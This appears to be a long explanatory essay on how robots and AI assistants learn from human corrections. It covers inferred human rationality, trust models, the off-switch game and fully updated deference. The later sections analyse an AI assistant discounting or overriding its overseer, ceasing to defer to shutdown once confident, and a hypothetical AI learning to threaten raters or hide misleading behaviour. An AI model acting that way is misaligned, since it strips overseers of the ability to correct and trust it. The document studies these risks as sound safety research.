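The training losses for comparisons and demonstrations give less weight to feedback to which the model assigns low probability, whatever the reason. In robotics, Bobu and colleagues use a narrower criterion. Their robot learns little from a correction when none of the goals it can represent would explain it.

In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup near the table, but the robot's list of features does not include height above the table. Suppose the list includes only how direct the path is and how far it stays from a laptop. An ordinary learner treats the push as a correction to something on the list, so it changes the weight of whichever feature the push affected. The robot might then stay farther from the laptop but still carry the cup too high.

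*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mistake in reverse. A woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the robot tracks only the arm's height above the table. The push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. Keeping a probability for every goal on the robot's list does not prevent this, because the probabilities only compare those goals with one another. If the hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning it leaves out what the person wants, the best goal on the list can still be wrong.

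### The noisily rational human

To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of how people choose pushes. The usual one, which treats people as noisily rational, is the formula from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* with costs in place of scores:

P(push | goal, *β*) = exp(−*β* × cost of the push under the goal) / sum of the same expression over every push the person could have made

The cost includes both the resulting path and the effort of pushing. Researchers call *β* the inverse temperature, after a similar formula in physics in which hotter systems behave more randomly.

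Most earlier methods fix *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the goal. They call the inferred *β* the robot's situational confidence. The robot keeps a probability for each combination of *β* and goal, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each push. High values of *β* become more probable if the push makes sense under some goal, and low values become more probable if it looks odd under every goal, because low values allow for odd pushes. When *β* is zero, a push provides no evidence about the goal.

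### Two goals and two values of *β*

In an invented example of this effect, a robot assigns equal probability to two goals, taking a short path and avoiding the laptop. The person can push the robot's arm in four directions. Pushing down scores a little better under the laptop goal than under the short-path goal, because it happens to swing the arm slightly away from the laptop.

| Push | Cost if the goal is a short path | Cost if the goal is to avoid the laptop |
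|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0 | 2 |
| Sideways, away from the laptop | 2 | 0 |
| Down | 2 | 1 |
| Up | 2 | 2 |

The person pushes down. With *β* fixed at 3, the probability of that push is 0.002 under the short-path goal and 0.047 under the laptop goal. Neither goal explains the push well, but the push is about 19 times more likely under the laptop goal, so the robot's belief in that goal rises from 50% to 95%, even though the person was not thinking about the laptop.

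Now suppose the robot also considers a *β* of 0 and starts with equal belief in all four combinations.

| Goal | *β* | Probability of a downward push | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 3 | 0.002 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Avoid the laptop | 3 | 0.047 | 25% | 8.6% |
| Short path | 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 45.5% |
| Avoid the laptop | 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 45.5% |

The robot's belief in the laptop goal rises only to 54%, so it has learned almost nothing about the goal. It is now 91% sure that *β* is 0, and a second downward push would make it even surer.

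If the person had pushed sideways, the laptop goal would have explained the push perfectly. The robot's belief in that goal would have risen to 83% with *β* inferred, compared with 99.7% with *β* fixed at 3. Inferring *β* therefore slows learning somewhat even when the robot can represent what the person wants. The difference is much larger if the robot starts out confident. If it had been 95% sure of the short-path goal, the same push would have raised its belief in the laptop goal to 95% with *β* fixed, but only to 20% with *β* inferred. A robot that infers *β* can attribute a correction to the person's unreliability and keep the belief it already holds, even though another goal on its list fits the correction.

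### Estimating *β* during a push

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, because real goals are weightings of several features and can take any value in a continuous range. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate *β* from how efficient the push was:

estimated *β* = *k* / (2*λ* × (size of the actual push² − size of the gentlest sufficient push²))

The gentlest sufficient push is the smallest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount as the actual push. *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and *λ* sets how much effort matters. Suppose *k*/2*λ* is 1 and a person pushes with a strength of 5. If the gentlest sufficient push is 4.9, the estimate is about 1. If it is 1, the estimate is 0.04. For example, someone who pushes hard sideways and lowers the cup by a centimetre was probably not trying to lower it.

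The robot then converts the estimate into a probability that it can explain the push. For this it uses a set of recorded pushes for which the researchers knew what each person was correcting. The probability scales the update:

new weights = old weights − *α* × P(explained) × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The weights determine how much each feature adds to a path's cost, and *α* is an ordinary step size. When P(explained) is 1, the robot updates the weights as much as earlier methods would, and when it is 0, the weights do not change. If the robot tracks height, a strong push straight down can still produce the full update, however far it moves the arm from its plan, because the size of a push alone does not reduce the update.

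### Demonstrations that fit and demonstrations that do not

Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of *β* from 0.01 to 100.

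When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations let the robot identify the right goal with high confidence. The most likely *β* was 100 for one good demonstration and about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop, but the robot still identified the goal. When participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the robot's list, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the goals at the lowest values of *β*.

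Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In one, participants' paths again avoided their bodies but started from a different position, so some also stayed clear of the laptop. From those paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other participants' paths ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 together.

In the other test, participants kept the cup close to the table, a feature that was on the list. The robot measured this by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so in the ideal demonstration the cup would drop straight to the table and slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. A single demonstration like this left the robot with low confidence about the goal, but all 12 together pointed to the right one. Low confidence can also mean, then, that the robot measures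 a feature differently from how people think about it. A robot that ignored each demonstration it couldn't explain well as it arrived could have discarded the evidence it needed.

### The user study

To test corrections, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 more people, who each pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this test. The researchers calculated afterwards what *β* would have been if the robot had known about different sets of features. *β* was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot did not know also noticeably changed the features it knew, so a robot with a fixed *β* would have learned false lessons from them.

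The main study tested learning during the task. Its 12 participants had never used the robot, and ten had technical backgrounds. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants saw the faulty movement and the desired one, practised, and then corrected the robot in two recorded rounds. They did this once with a robot that used a fixed *β* and once with a robot that estimated it, without knowing how either worked.

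The researchers measured regret, here the gap between the features of the robot's actual path and those of the ideal path. They also measured how far the robot's weights wandered during learning. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated *β* had lower regret (p = 0.001) and its weights wandered less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the two methods. In a survey, participants said the robot that estimated *β* did less unintended learning, such as spoiling parts of the task that were already right.

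The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a small loss on corrections that the robot could explain. The researchers also chose what participants should want, and they calibrated the robot on the same kinds of pushes it later received. In a home, people would push for reasons the calibration didn't cover.

### What damping leaves undone

The same survey found no significant difference in whether participants felt that the robot had done the task as they wanted or had understood them. This is unsurprising for a method that only prevents wrong lessons. If the robot cannot represent the cup's angle, it may keep its other behavior intact, but it will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle until the person pushes again. Bobu and colleagues described the 2018 version as a first step, and wrote that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

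The harm from discounting a correction depends on the plan the robot returns to. The robot is right to ignore a push if it was moving safely and a passer-by bumped its arm, but returning to its original plan is dangerous if someone pushed the arm because a cup it was carrying was about to spill over a child.

The method also works best when the list of possible goals is short. Bobu and colleagues concede that a longer list makes the robot more likely to mistake a missing goal for slight noise. It would then learn the wrong lesson with high confidence, as it did when people's paths happened to avoid the laptop. One correction cannot reveal this mistake, so the robot needs many varied corrections, such that each wrong goal fails to explain at least some of them. A neural network that can represent almost any goal would need even more.

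The robot also cannot tell whether its list of goals or its model of people is wrong. The people who gave the gradual demonstrations near the table had a goal that was on the list, but they did not pursue it as the formula expected. Someone who changes their mind halfway through can also look unreliable, because no single goal explains both the early pushes and the late ones. Bobu and colleagues leave changing preferences to later work.

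Their 2020 paper also describes responses to low confidence other than damping. A robot giving physical assistance might ignore the correction, while one working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification.

### Asking about a neglected feature

A question helps most if the robot can say what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) find likely topics for questions by measuring how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. People who are careful about a cup's angle keep it nearly constant, but the cup's distance from a laptop may vary widely if they aren't thinking about the laptop. Wide variation could also mean that they don't care about the laptop, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

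Twelve people taught a Franka robot arm under three conditions: they received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard it name the feature it was unsure of. The researchers scored the learned goals on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Scores rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people only watched. People who watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

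The improvement was small, and it depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. When the robot named a feature, it could assume that people had focused on that feature and give their demonstrations more weight as evidence about it. Without this extra weight, scores fell by 0.017 in that condition too. When all three conditions used the extra weight, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort of teaching, and participants did not clearly prefer it.

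In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with pairs of movements for the user to choose between. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features but discards its beliefs about the neglected one, so it asks mainly about that feature. This is a selective version of the reset that suits a sudden change in a user's opinion. In simulations, the robot scored 13% higher after five questions than one that kept all its old beliefs. In a study with 12 people, the selective reset and an explanation of what to look at each improved learning, and combining them worked best. People rated choosing between movements as much less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 compared with 31.7 on a standard questionnaire), though the difference in overall workload was not significant.

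In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature the person had neglected, so the studies do not show how people would respond to a robot that asked about the wrong feature. Neither method can ask about a feature that is missing from the robot's list.

### Adding the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot responds to low confidence by adding to its list of features. If the estimated *β* falls below a threshold, the robot stops and asks the person for feature traces. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach distance from a laptop, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

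A neural network then learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with positions in place of responses and the network's values in place of rewards. Every earlier position in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions gives 741 comparisons. Further comparisons train the network to give all the traces similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push that it could not explain and learns from it in the ordinary way, because it now has a feature that the push could be about.

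The researchers compared this method, FERL, with a neural network that learned the whole goal from demonstrations. They tested three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. FERL's learned goals were closer to the true ones at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. FERL improved steadily with more data, but the network did not.

Twelve newcomers then taught the robot three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much more accurate than random ones and not significantly less accurate than an expert's. When the robot combined the newcomers' features with an expert's corrections, it still learned better goals than the network did from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

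But the researchers had told the newcomers which feature to teach, and most users would have to work that out themselves. All 12 newcomers also had technical backgrounds. Features such as comfort may be too abstract to teach by moving an arm. False alarms would also waste people's effort, since a robot that mistook a clumsy push for a missing feature would ask for ten traces of something it already knew. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that, before the robot starts work, people can teach it each feature separately and then show it how to combine them.

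Traces can also be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from everything nearby. They let the person move the objects instead, while the robot repeats the same movement. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models learned from movements of the arm that only the laptop mattered. One of the models learned the right feature when the laptop moved and the arm's path stayed the same. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so they have not yet shown that ordinary users would choose informative ones.

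A robot can also learn from its movement before a correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people. They trained models to rate each corrected movement above the one it replaced, and to rate the robot's behaviour as getting worse just before someone intervened. The comparison with the replaced movement was better for inferring the person's goal, while the period before the correction helped predict when people would intervene. The method gets more information from each correction, but it infers goals only from a fixed grid of possible positions, so it would not discover a different kind of wish.

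### Corrections in words

A spoken correction can name the missing feature directly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot is told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, the model proposes a new feature and writes code to measure it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. The related *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out from an instruction which parts of a demonstration are irrelevant.

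The ability to broaden and remove features mattered. An earlier method that only adds features scored 1.00, the best possible score, in a simulated task where a feature was missing, but 0.59 where the robot needed to broaden a feature it already had. The method with all three kinds of edit scored consistently higher overall than the alternatives.

The same approach could help the meeting assistant. Repeated ratings of 2 would not reveal that moving a meeting had embarrassed a junior colleague, but one typed sentence could, and a language model could then add colleagues' feelings to the list of features. The assistant would rely on the language model, as the robot arm relied on *β*, to judge whether its existing features explain the feedback, and this can fail in a similar way. If the language model classifies the complaint as one about punctuality, the assistant will adjust the weight on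 punctuality without adding the new feature.

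## How discounting surprise can shut out genuine corrections

A complaint about an action an assistant was sure of is evidence about both whether the action was wrong and whether the person complaining is reliable. Bobu and colleagues' robot lowers its estimate of *β* when no goal on its list explains a push, and an assistant can treat a reviewer's verdicts in the same way. If the assistant is wrong about the action, it will then lose trust in the person who could have corrected it.

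### A model of belief and trust

Suppose a company's overseer reviews what the meeting assistant does. The assistant is 99% sure that moving a meeting without asking is fine, and 80% sure that the overseer is reliable. A reliable overseer is always right, while an unreliable one answers "fine" or "wrong" at random. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model of this kind in 2003, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival.

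After the overseer says "wrong", the assistant multiplies the probability of each combination of possibilities by the chance of hearing "wrong" if that combination is true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Action | Overseer | Probability before | Chance of "wrong" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Reliable | 79.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Fine | Unreliable | 19.8% | 0.5 | 91.7% |
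| Wrong | Reliable | 0.8% | 1 | 7.4% |
| Wrong | Unreliable | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.9% |

The assistant's belief that the action is fine falls only from 99% to 92%, while its trust in the overseer falls from 80% to 7%. This calculation is correct. The assistant initially thought the overseer was much more likely to be unreliable than the action was to be wrong, so it blames the overseer.

The loss of trust also weakens the effect of the overseer's feedback on other matters. Suppose the overseer next objects to the assistant's habit of booking early flights, which the assistant is 90% sure is fine. With trust at 80%, the objection would have lowered that confidence to 50%, but with trust at 7%, it lowers it only to 89%.

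### Tracking the two beliefs together or separately

If the overseer keeps saying "wrong" about the same action, the result depends on how the assistant stores its beliefs. It can keep all four rows of the table and update them after each complaint. Or it can keep only two numbers, its belief about the action and its trust in the overseer, and treat them as unrelated when the next complaint arrives.

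| Complaints so far | Together: action is fine | Together: overseer is reliable | Separately: action is fine | Separately: overseer is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| 1 | 91.7% | 7.4% | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 13.8% | 90.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 24.2% | 90.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 39.0% | 90.2% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 43.4% | 56.1% | 90.2% | 0.01% |

An assistant that tracks the beliefs together changes its mind at the fifth complaint. An unreliable overseer has only a 1 in 32 chance of saying "wrong" five times in a row, so repeated complaints gradually become evidence that the overseer is reliable. If the assistant stores the beliefs separately, its belief settles at about 90% and its trust in the overseer falls to zero, after which no number of complaints will change its mind.

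The separate version loses the connection between the two beliefs. After one complaint, the overseer can be reliable only if the action is wrong, so the chance that both are true is 7.4%. An assistant that has kept only the two totals multiplies 8.3% by 7.4% and gets 0.6%, which removes most of the probability from the one explanation that later complaints would support.

Merdes and colleagues regard the joint calculation as correct but doubt that real agents can perform it. Nobody knows what a source will later report, so an agent would have to remember every report and recalculate from the start. An assistant with one overseer has an easier task because it can keep two beliefs about each action, one assuming the overseer is reliable and one assuming they are not, plus a single number for how much it trusts the overseer.

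The joint version has faults too. Merdes and colleagues object that its conclusions always depend on the trust the agent started with. If the assistant had begun with 20% trust instead of 80%, it would have needed nine complaints before its confidence in its action fell below 50%. The model is also brittle because it assumes that a reliable overseer never errs. If the overseer says "wrong" four times and then "fine" once about the same action, the assistant concludes that the overseer is certainly unreliable, and its confidence returns to 99%.

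### When an overseer's errors repeat

Repeated complaints are informative only if an unreliable overseer would be less likely than a reliable one to repeat them. Someone who has misread the company's policy will give the same wrong verdict every time. If an unreliable overseer decides at random once and then repeats that answer, the assistant learns nothing from complaints after the first. Its belief stays at 91.7% and its trust at 7.4%, even if it tracks the two together. If an unreliable overseer instead repeats the previous answer 90% of the time, the assistant needs 25 complaints before its belief drops below 50%.

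A second opinion has much more effect. Suppose several overseers each have an independent 80% chance of being reliable. After one says "wrong", the assistant is still 92% confident that it was right. Its confidence falls to 55% if a second overseer also says "wrong", and to 12% if a third does. Its trust in the first overseer rises from 7% to 40% and then to 78%.

People's trust changes in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, told participants that a source had asserted something unlikely, then that further sources agreed. Trust fell after the first assertion and rose as more sources agreed. It fell again when participants learned that the sources might share a poor background, such as attending the same low-quality school. Three reviewers trained on the same faulty manual should likewise count for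 less than three who were not.

### Judging sources by whether they agree

Researchers who study testimony distinguish two ways to estimate how reliable a source is. An outcome-based estimate compares past reports with what turned out to be true, as when a manufacturer checks a pregnancy test against later births. An expectation-based estimate depends on how well a report fits what one already believes. The assistant in the trust model uses an expectation-based estimate because it never finds out whether the action was really fine.

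In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents that each received ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true. Some agents adjusted their trust in the source according to whether its reports fitted their beliefs, while others assumed throughout that it was right two-thirds of the time. The two groups were about equally accurate. Merdes and colleagues found the same for a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model that stored belief and trust separately.

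They also gave the agents an accurate starting belief, equal to how often claims of that kind were true. This helped the agents judge their sources, but when the starting belief was close to 0 or 1, the agents that adjusted their trust almost ignored the reports. An assistant that starts out 99% confident also has a starting belief close to 1, but with no guarantee that it is accurate.

A rival model by Erik Olsson allows for sources, such as liars, who are wrong more often than right. This can lead an assistant to treat complaints as evidence that its action is fine. Suppose the assistant uses Olsson's equations, starts 99% sure that the action is fine, and expects the overseer to be right 67% of the time. Two complaints lower its belief to 98% and its estimate of the overseer's accuracy to 41%. Since 41% is worse than chance, a third complaint counts as evidence that the action is fine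 and raises the belief to 98.6%. A fourth raises it to 99.3%, which is higher than before the first complaint.

Groups of simulated agents can split in this way. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes networks that settled into opposed camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. In *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), agents that did not communicate became polarised only if they judged sources by agreement, and communication made the polarisation worse. All of these agents were trying to be accurate, not to protect their opinions, and differences in the evidence they happened to receive were enough to divide them.

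### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a puzzle with a similar structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains that someone who knows a claim is true can infer that any evidence against it is misleading. Since misleading evidence should be disregarded, it seems to follow that people should disregard all evidence against anything they know. In the encyclopedia's example, you know your car is in the car park when a dependable colleague reports seeing a car just like it towed away. By this reasoning you could dismiss the colleague's report, then a phone call from the towing company, and then the empty parking space.

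Gilbert Harman replied in 1973 that new evidence can change what you know. Once your colleague has spoken, you may no longer know where your car is, so you can no longer infer that the report is misleading. A version of this reply can be worked out numerically in the trust model. The assistant is 99% sure that the action is fine, but it should be only 92% sure that a complaint about the action would be mistaken, because complaints are nine times as likely about wrong actions as about fine ones.

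Kripke was not satisfied with Harman's reply, because a dogmatist can resolve to ignore contrary evidence before it arrives. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) stresses that the original argument concerned such a resolution. Harman's reply never applies to someone who keeps it. A developer who chooses a redescending loss makes a similar resolution for the model, since extreme contradictions will have almost no influence on it.

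The 2016 paper defends the resolution for people who know the claim and care most about not losing a true belief. A value learner can't tell whether it qualifies by examining its own beliefs. An assistant that is wrongly 99% sure has the same reasons to make the resolution as one that is rightly 99% sure.

Harman's reply also permits ignoring weak evidence. A single complaint may be too weak to overturn what the assistant believes, but if the assistant discards each complaint for that reason, the complaints can never add up. The encyclopedia connects this problem with Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron using tiny charged drops and left out many whose measurements were far from the value he considered plausible. This made his result more precise, and he won a Nobel Prize. The philosopher Rachel Fraser considers such filtering circular because the theory being tested is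 used to select the data that test it. Fujisawa and colleagues' method of deleting the labels to which a trained model assigns the lowest probability is circular in the same way, and it too can work well when the theory is mostly right.

### The case for discounting

The assistant's reluctance to believe the overseer could be justified. Suppose 99% of its actions really are fine, and overseers are right 90% of the time, as in the trust model. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,900 are fine, and overseers wrongly object to 990 of them. They rightly object to 90 of the 100 bad ones. So 11 out of every 12 objections are mistaken, and an assistant that accepted them all would abandon 11 good actions for every bad one.

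Overseers can also be deceived or impersonated. Someone might show a reviewer a doctored record of what the assistant did, and the reviewer would sincerely object to something that never happened. An attacker who takes over a reviewer's account could teach the assistant to stop flagging suspicious invoices. People allow for the risk that feedback is unreliable. In an experiment with unreliable feedback, *Disinformation elicits learning biases* found that more credible feedback had a greater effect on what participants did next.

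In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally compared two robots that receive a series of orders from a person and see each order before acting. One obeys every order. The other uses the orders to infer what the person wants, then does whatever best serves those wishes. If the person always orders the best action, no robot can do better than the obedient one. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that infers preferences correctly does at least as well as the obedient one and can do better, but only by disobeying some orders.

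The result depends on a correct model of the person. Milli and colleagues also tested robots that had the wrong list of features. A robot with superfluous features tended to obey more and lost little. A robot that lacked a feature the person cared about disobeyed too often, because it could not represent the reason for the order, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. The researchers propose using a person's first few orders to check for missing features. A robot with the right features should agree with nearly all of these orders, because it has so little other evidence about what the person wants. If it would have disobeyed many of them, it probably lacks a feature and should fall back on obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obeying.

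### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied the special case in which the order is to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot must decide whether to take an action without knowing its value, *U*, to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

A person who knows *U* and chooses perfectly will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. The robot can compare its options as follows:

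value of waiting = average of max(*U*, 0)

value of not waiting = max(average of *U*, 0)

The robot does at least as well on average by letting the person decide as by deciding itself, because the person can reject the bad cases one at a time, while the robot must accept or reject all the cases together. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that free evidence never makes a rational decision worse on average.

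The advantage of waiting shrinks if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose a fine action gains the company 1 and a wrong one loses it *L*. The assistant is 99% sure that the action is fine and thinks the overseer is right 90% of the time. Acting without waiting is worth 0.99 − 0.01*L*, and waiting is worth 0.891 − 0.001*L*, so waiting is better only if *L* exceeds 11. The same threshold applies after the overseer has said "wrong", since the odds that the action is fine are then 11 to 1. An assistant with these beliefs that simply maximises expected value would override the overseer whenever a mistake would lose less than 11 times what success would gain.

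Now suppose the assistant is overconfident, and actions it is 99% sure about are fine only 90% of the time. If *L* is 5, it will act without waiting for the overseer and gain 0.4 on average. Waiting and accepting every verdict would have gained 0.76. The assistant cannot detect this loss from its own calculation, which uses the same mistaken 99%.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives further examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience to such a command should rest on something simpler than the system's whole model of human values, such as one small component that engineers can verify.

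### Fully updated deference

Even a system that defers at first has less reason to do so as it learns. In the example above, *L* must exceed 11 before the assistant waits. At 99.9% confidence, *L* must exceed 111, and at 99.99%, 1,111. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If a system lets people correct it only because it is unsure what they want, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn from them.

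The system may still be somewhat uncertain at that point and yet have no reason to defer. It might give several possible human goals a reasonable probability, but expect that nothing the overseer says would change those probabilities. It would then pursue the best compromise among the goals and treat a shutdown as a loss. It might also find another source of evidence, such as records of people's past choices, and prefer studying those to letting someone switch it off.

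A defender of the off-switch approach can reply that a system that has correctly learned what people want does not need correction. This reply holds if the system's list of possible goals included the true one and the system modelled people's errors accurately. Otherwise the system can become certain of the best wrong goal on its list, as the assistant might if it could not represent the junior colleague's embarrassment. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone to keep a system correctable, especially where the designers may have left something out.

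### Too much updating and too little

So far the feedback has been an honest, if sometimes mistaken, attempt to say what someone wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers a powerful hypothetical AI that can influence its own feedback. It learns somewhat as a brain does, with one process updating its picture of the world and another updating its desires to match a reward function more and more closely.

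Updating a system's desires too much is dangerous because no one can write a reward function without loopholes. If human approval is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable system could learn to want approval by any means, including threatening the people who give it. Byrnes does not expect standard remedies against overfitting to help, because they work only if the system learns the intended goal before the loophole. The system could learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since the first rule may be no more complicated and people react only when they notice they have been misled.

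Byrnes sees two dangers in the obvious response, which is to stop updating the system's desires at some point (a learning rate of zero). The lesser danger is that the result depends on accidents, such as which desires the system acquired first. The greater danger is that human concepts are vague. A system might learn to want "human flourishing" from familiar cases, then have to apply the phrase to technologies and ways of life that nobody had imagined when its desires were fixed. With updating switched off, nothing in its training would correct a bad extrapolation.

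A system could also protect its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as a person might avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction. It would behave the same way whether its desires were good or bad, but Byrnes points out that protecting them is good in the first case and bad in the second.

Byrnes's example of a fear of spiders resembles the assistant stuck at 90%. The thought of a spider triggers a strong reaction, which then counts as evidence that spiders are frightening. Encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not weaken the fear, although carefully designed exposure therapy can. This suggests changing the conditions under which a value learner receives a correction instead of repeating the correction.

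Byrnes offers no solution, but suggests that updating selectively is more promising than using one learning rate for everything. In Byrnes's account, people learn compassion mainly when others are physically present, and they do not unlearn it each time they get away with harming someone absent. A designer would need to know in advance which situations give trustworthy feedback.

### How language models take correction in a conversation

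When a user tells a chatbot that it is wrong, the correction becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next reply. It does not normally change the model's weights. Experiments on such replies therefore show whether a model uses corrections it has just read, but not how much it would learn from the same corrections in training.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models almost ideal feedback. When a model failed a problem, a second model that had the correct answer explained what was wrong without revealing it. The first model could try again up to ten times. The researchers tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 on nine tasks, and estimated how many problems each model would have solved if it had used all the good feedback.

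Every model levelled off below that target, usually after improving quickly for two to four rounds. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, even the best models remained 15–25% short. Jiang and colleagues then sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved on four of the tasks. In 63–100% of them, depending on task and version, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to apply it. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options.

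If the trap in the trust model explained this, the most confident models should have resisted correction most. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the words in a model's first answer. On five-digit multiplication, confidence had no significant relationship with how often two of the Llama models ended up right, and tests with other models and tasks gave similar results. The familiarity of the subject and the number of steps in the problem also made little difference. The measure of confidence is crude, since an answer can contain many predictable words and one uncertain digit, but the result does not support the idea that models resist correction because they are confident. Forcing models to avoid their earlier wrong answers helped but did not close the gap.

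In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues had a model answer a question with two options, then gave it advice from another model along with a statement of that adviser's accuracy. They sometimes showed the first model its own earlier answer and sometimes hid it. Models that could see their answer were more confident in it and less willing to change it. Yet they also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule would, and much more than they gave supporting advice. So the same model can be both too attached to its own answer and too easily swayed by criticism. Giving all criticism less weight would help with the second fault but worsen the first.

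A model can also repeat an error for reasons unrelated to trust. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, that called software tools and read an error message when a call failed. Seeing the failure raised the probability of the same call, among four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the failed call from the text, and little came from how they understood the error message. Telling them not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing it with a description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect. Larger models may respond quite differently to a person's correction than these very small ones did to error messages.

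Newer models make good use of feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with simulated user feedback and 86% without it. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it. When the problems came from users' complaints in real conversations, Gemini resolved 89% of them if it was given the feedback and 70% if it was not.

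The difficulty arose in judging the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where Gemini answered correctly only with the feedback, and asked a stronger model whether the answer given with or without feedback was better. The stronger model chose the corrected answer 55% of the time on the inserted errors, but only 34% of the time on the real complaints. The second figure is less certain, because their check on whether a real complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators. In a further test, Gemini itself was worse at recognising a correct answer on problems it could not have solved without feedback.

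Training could shut out genuine corrections even if a model follows corrections perfectly in conversation. A developer who used an AI judge to choose which user corrections to train on would lose many that the model could not have worked out for itself.

### A minimum weight for authenticated corrections

One remedy could be for the assistant to verify that a correction comes from an authorised overseer, and never let its trust in that overseer drop below a fixed level above zero. Suppose the floor is 20%, and the assistant stores belief and trust separately, as in the version that stayed at 90% forever. Each complaint after the first then divides the odds that the action is fine by 1.5, and the seventh complaint takes the assistant's belief that the action is fine below half. With a floor of 50%, the fourth complaint is enough.

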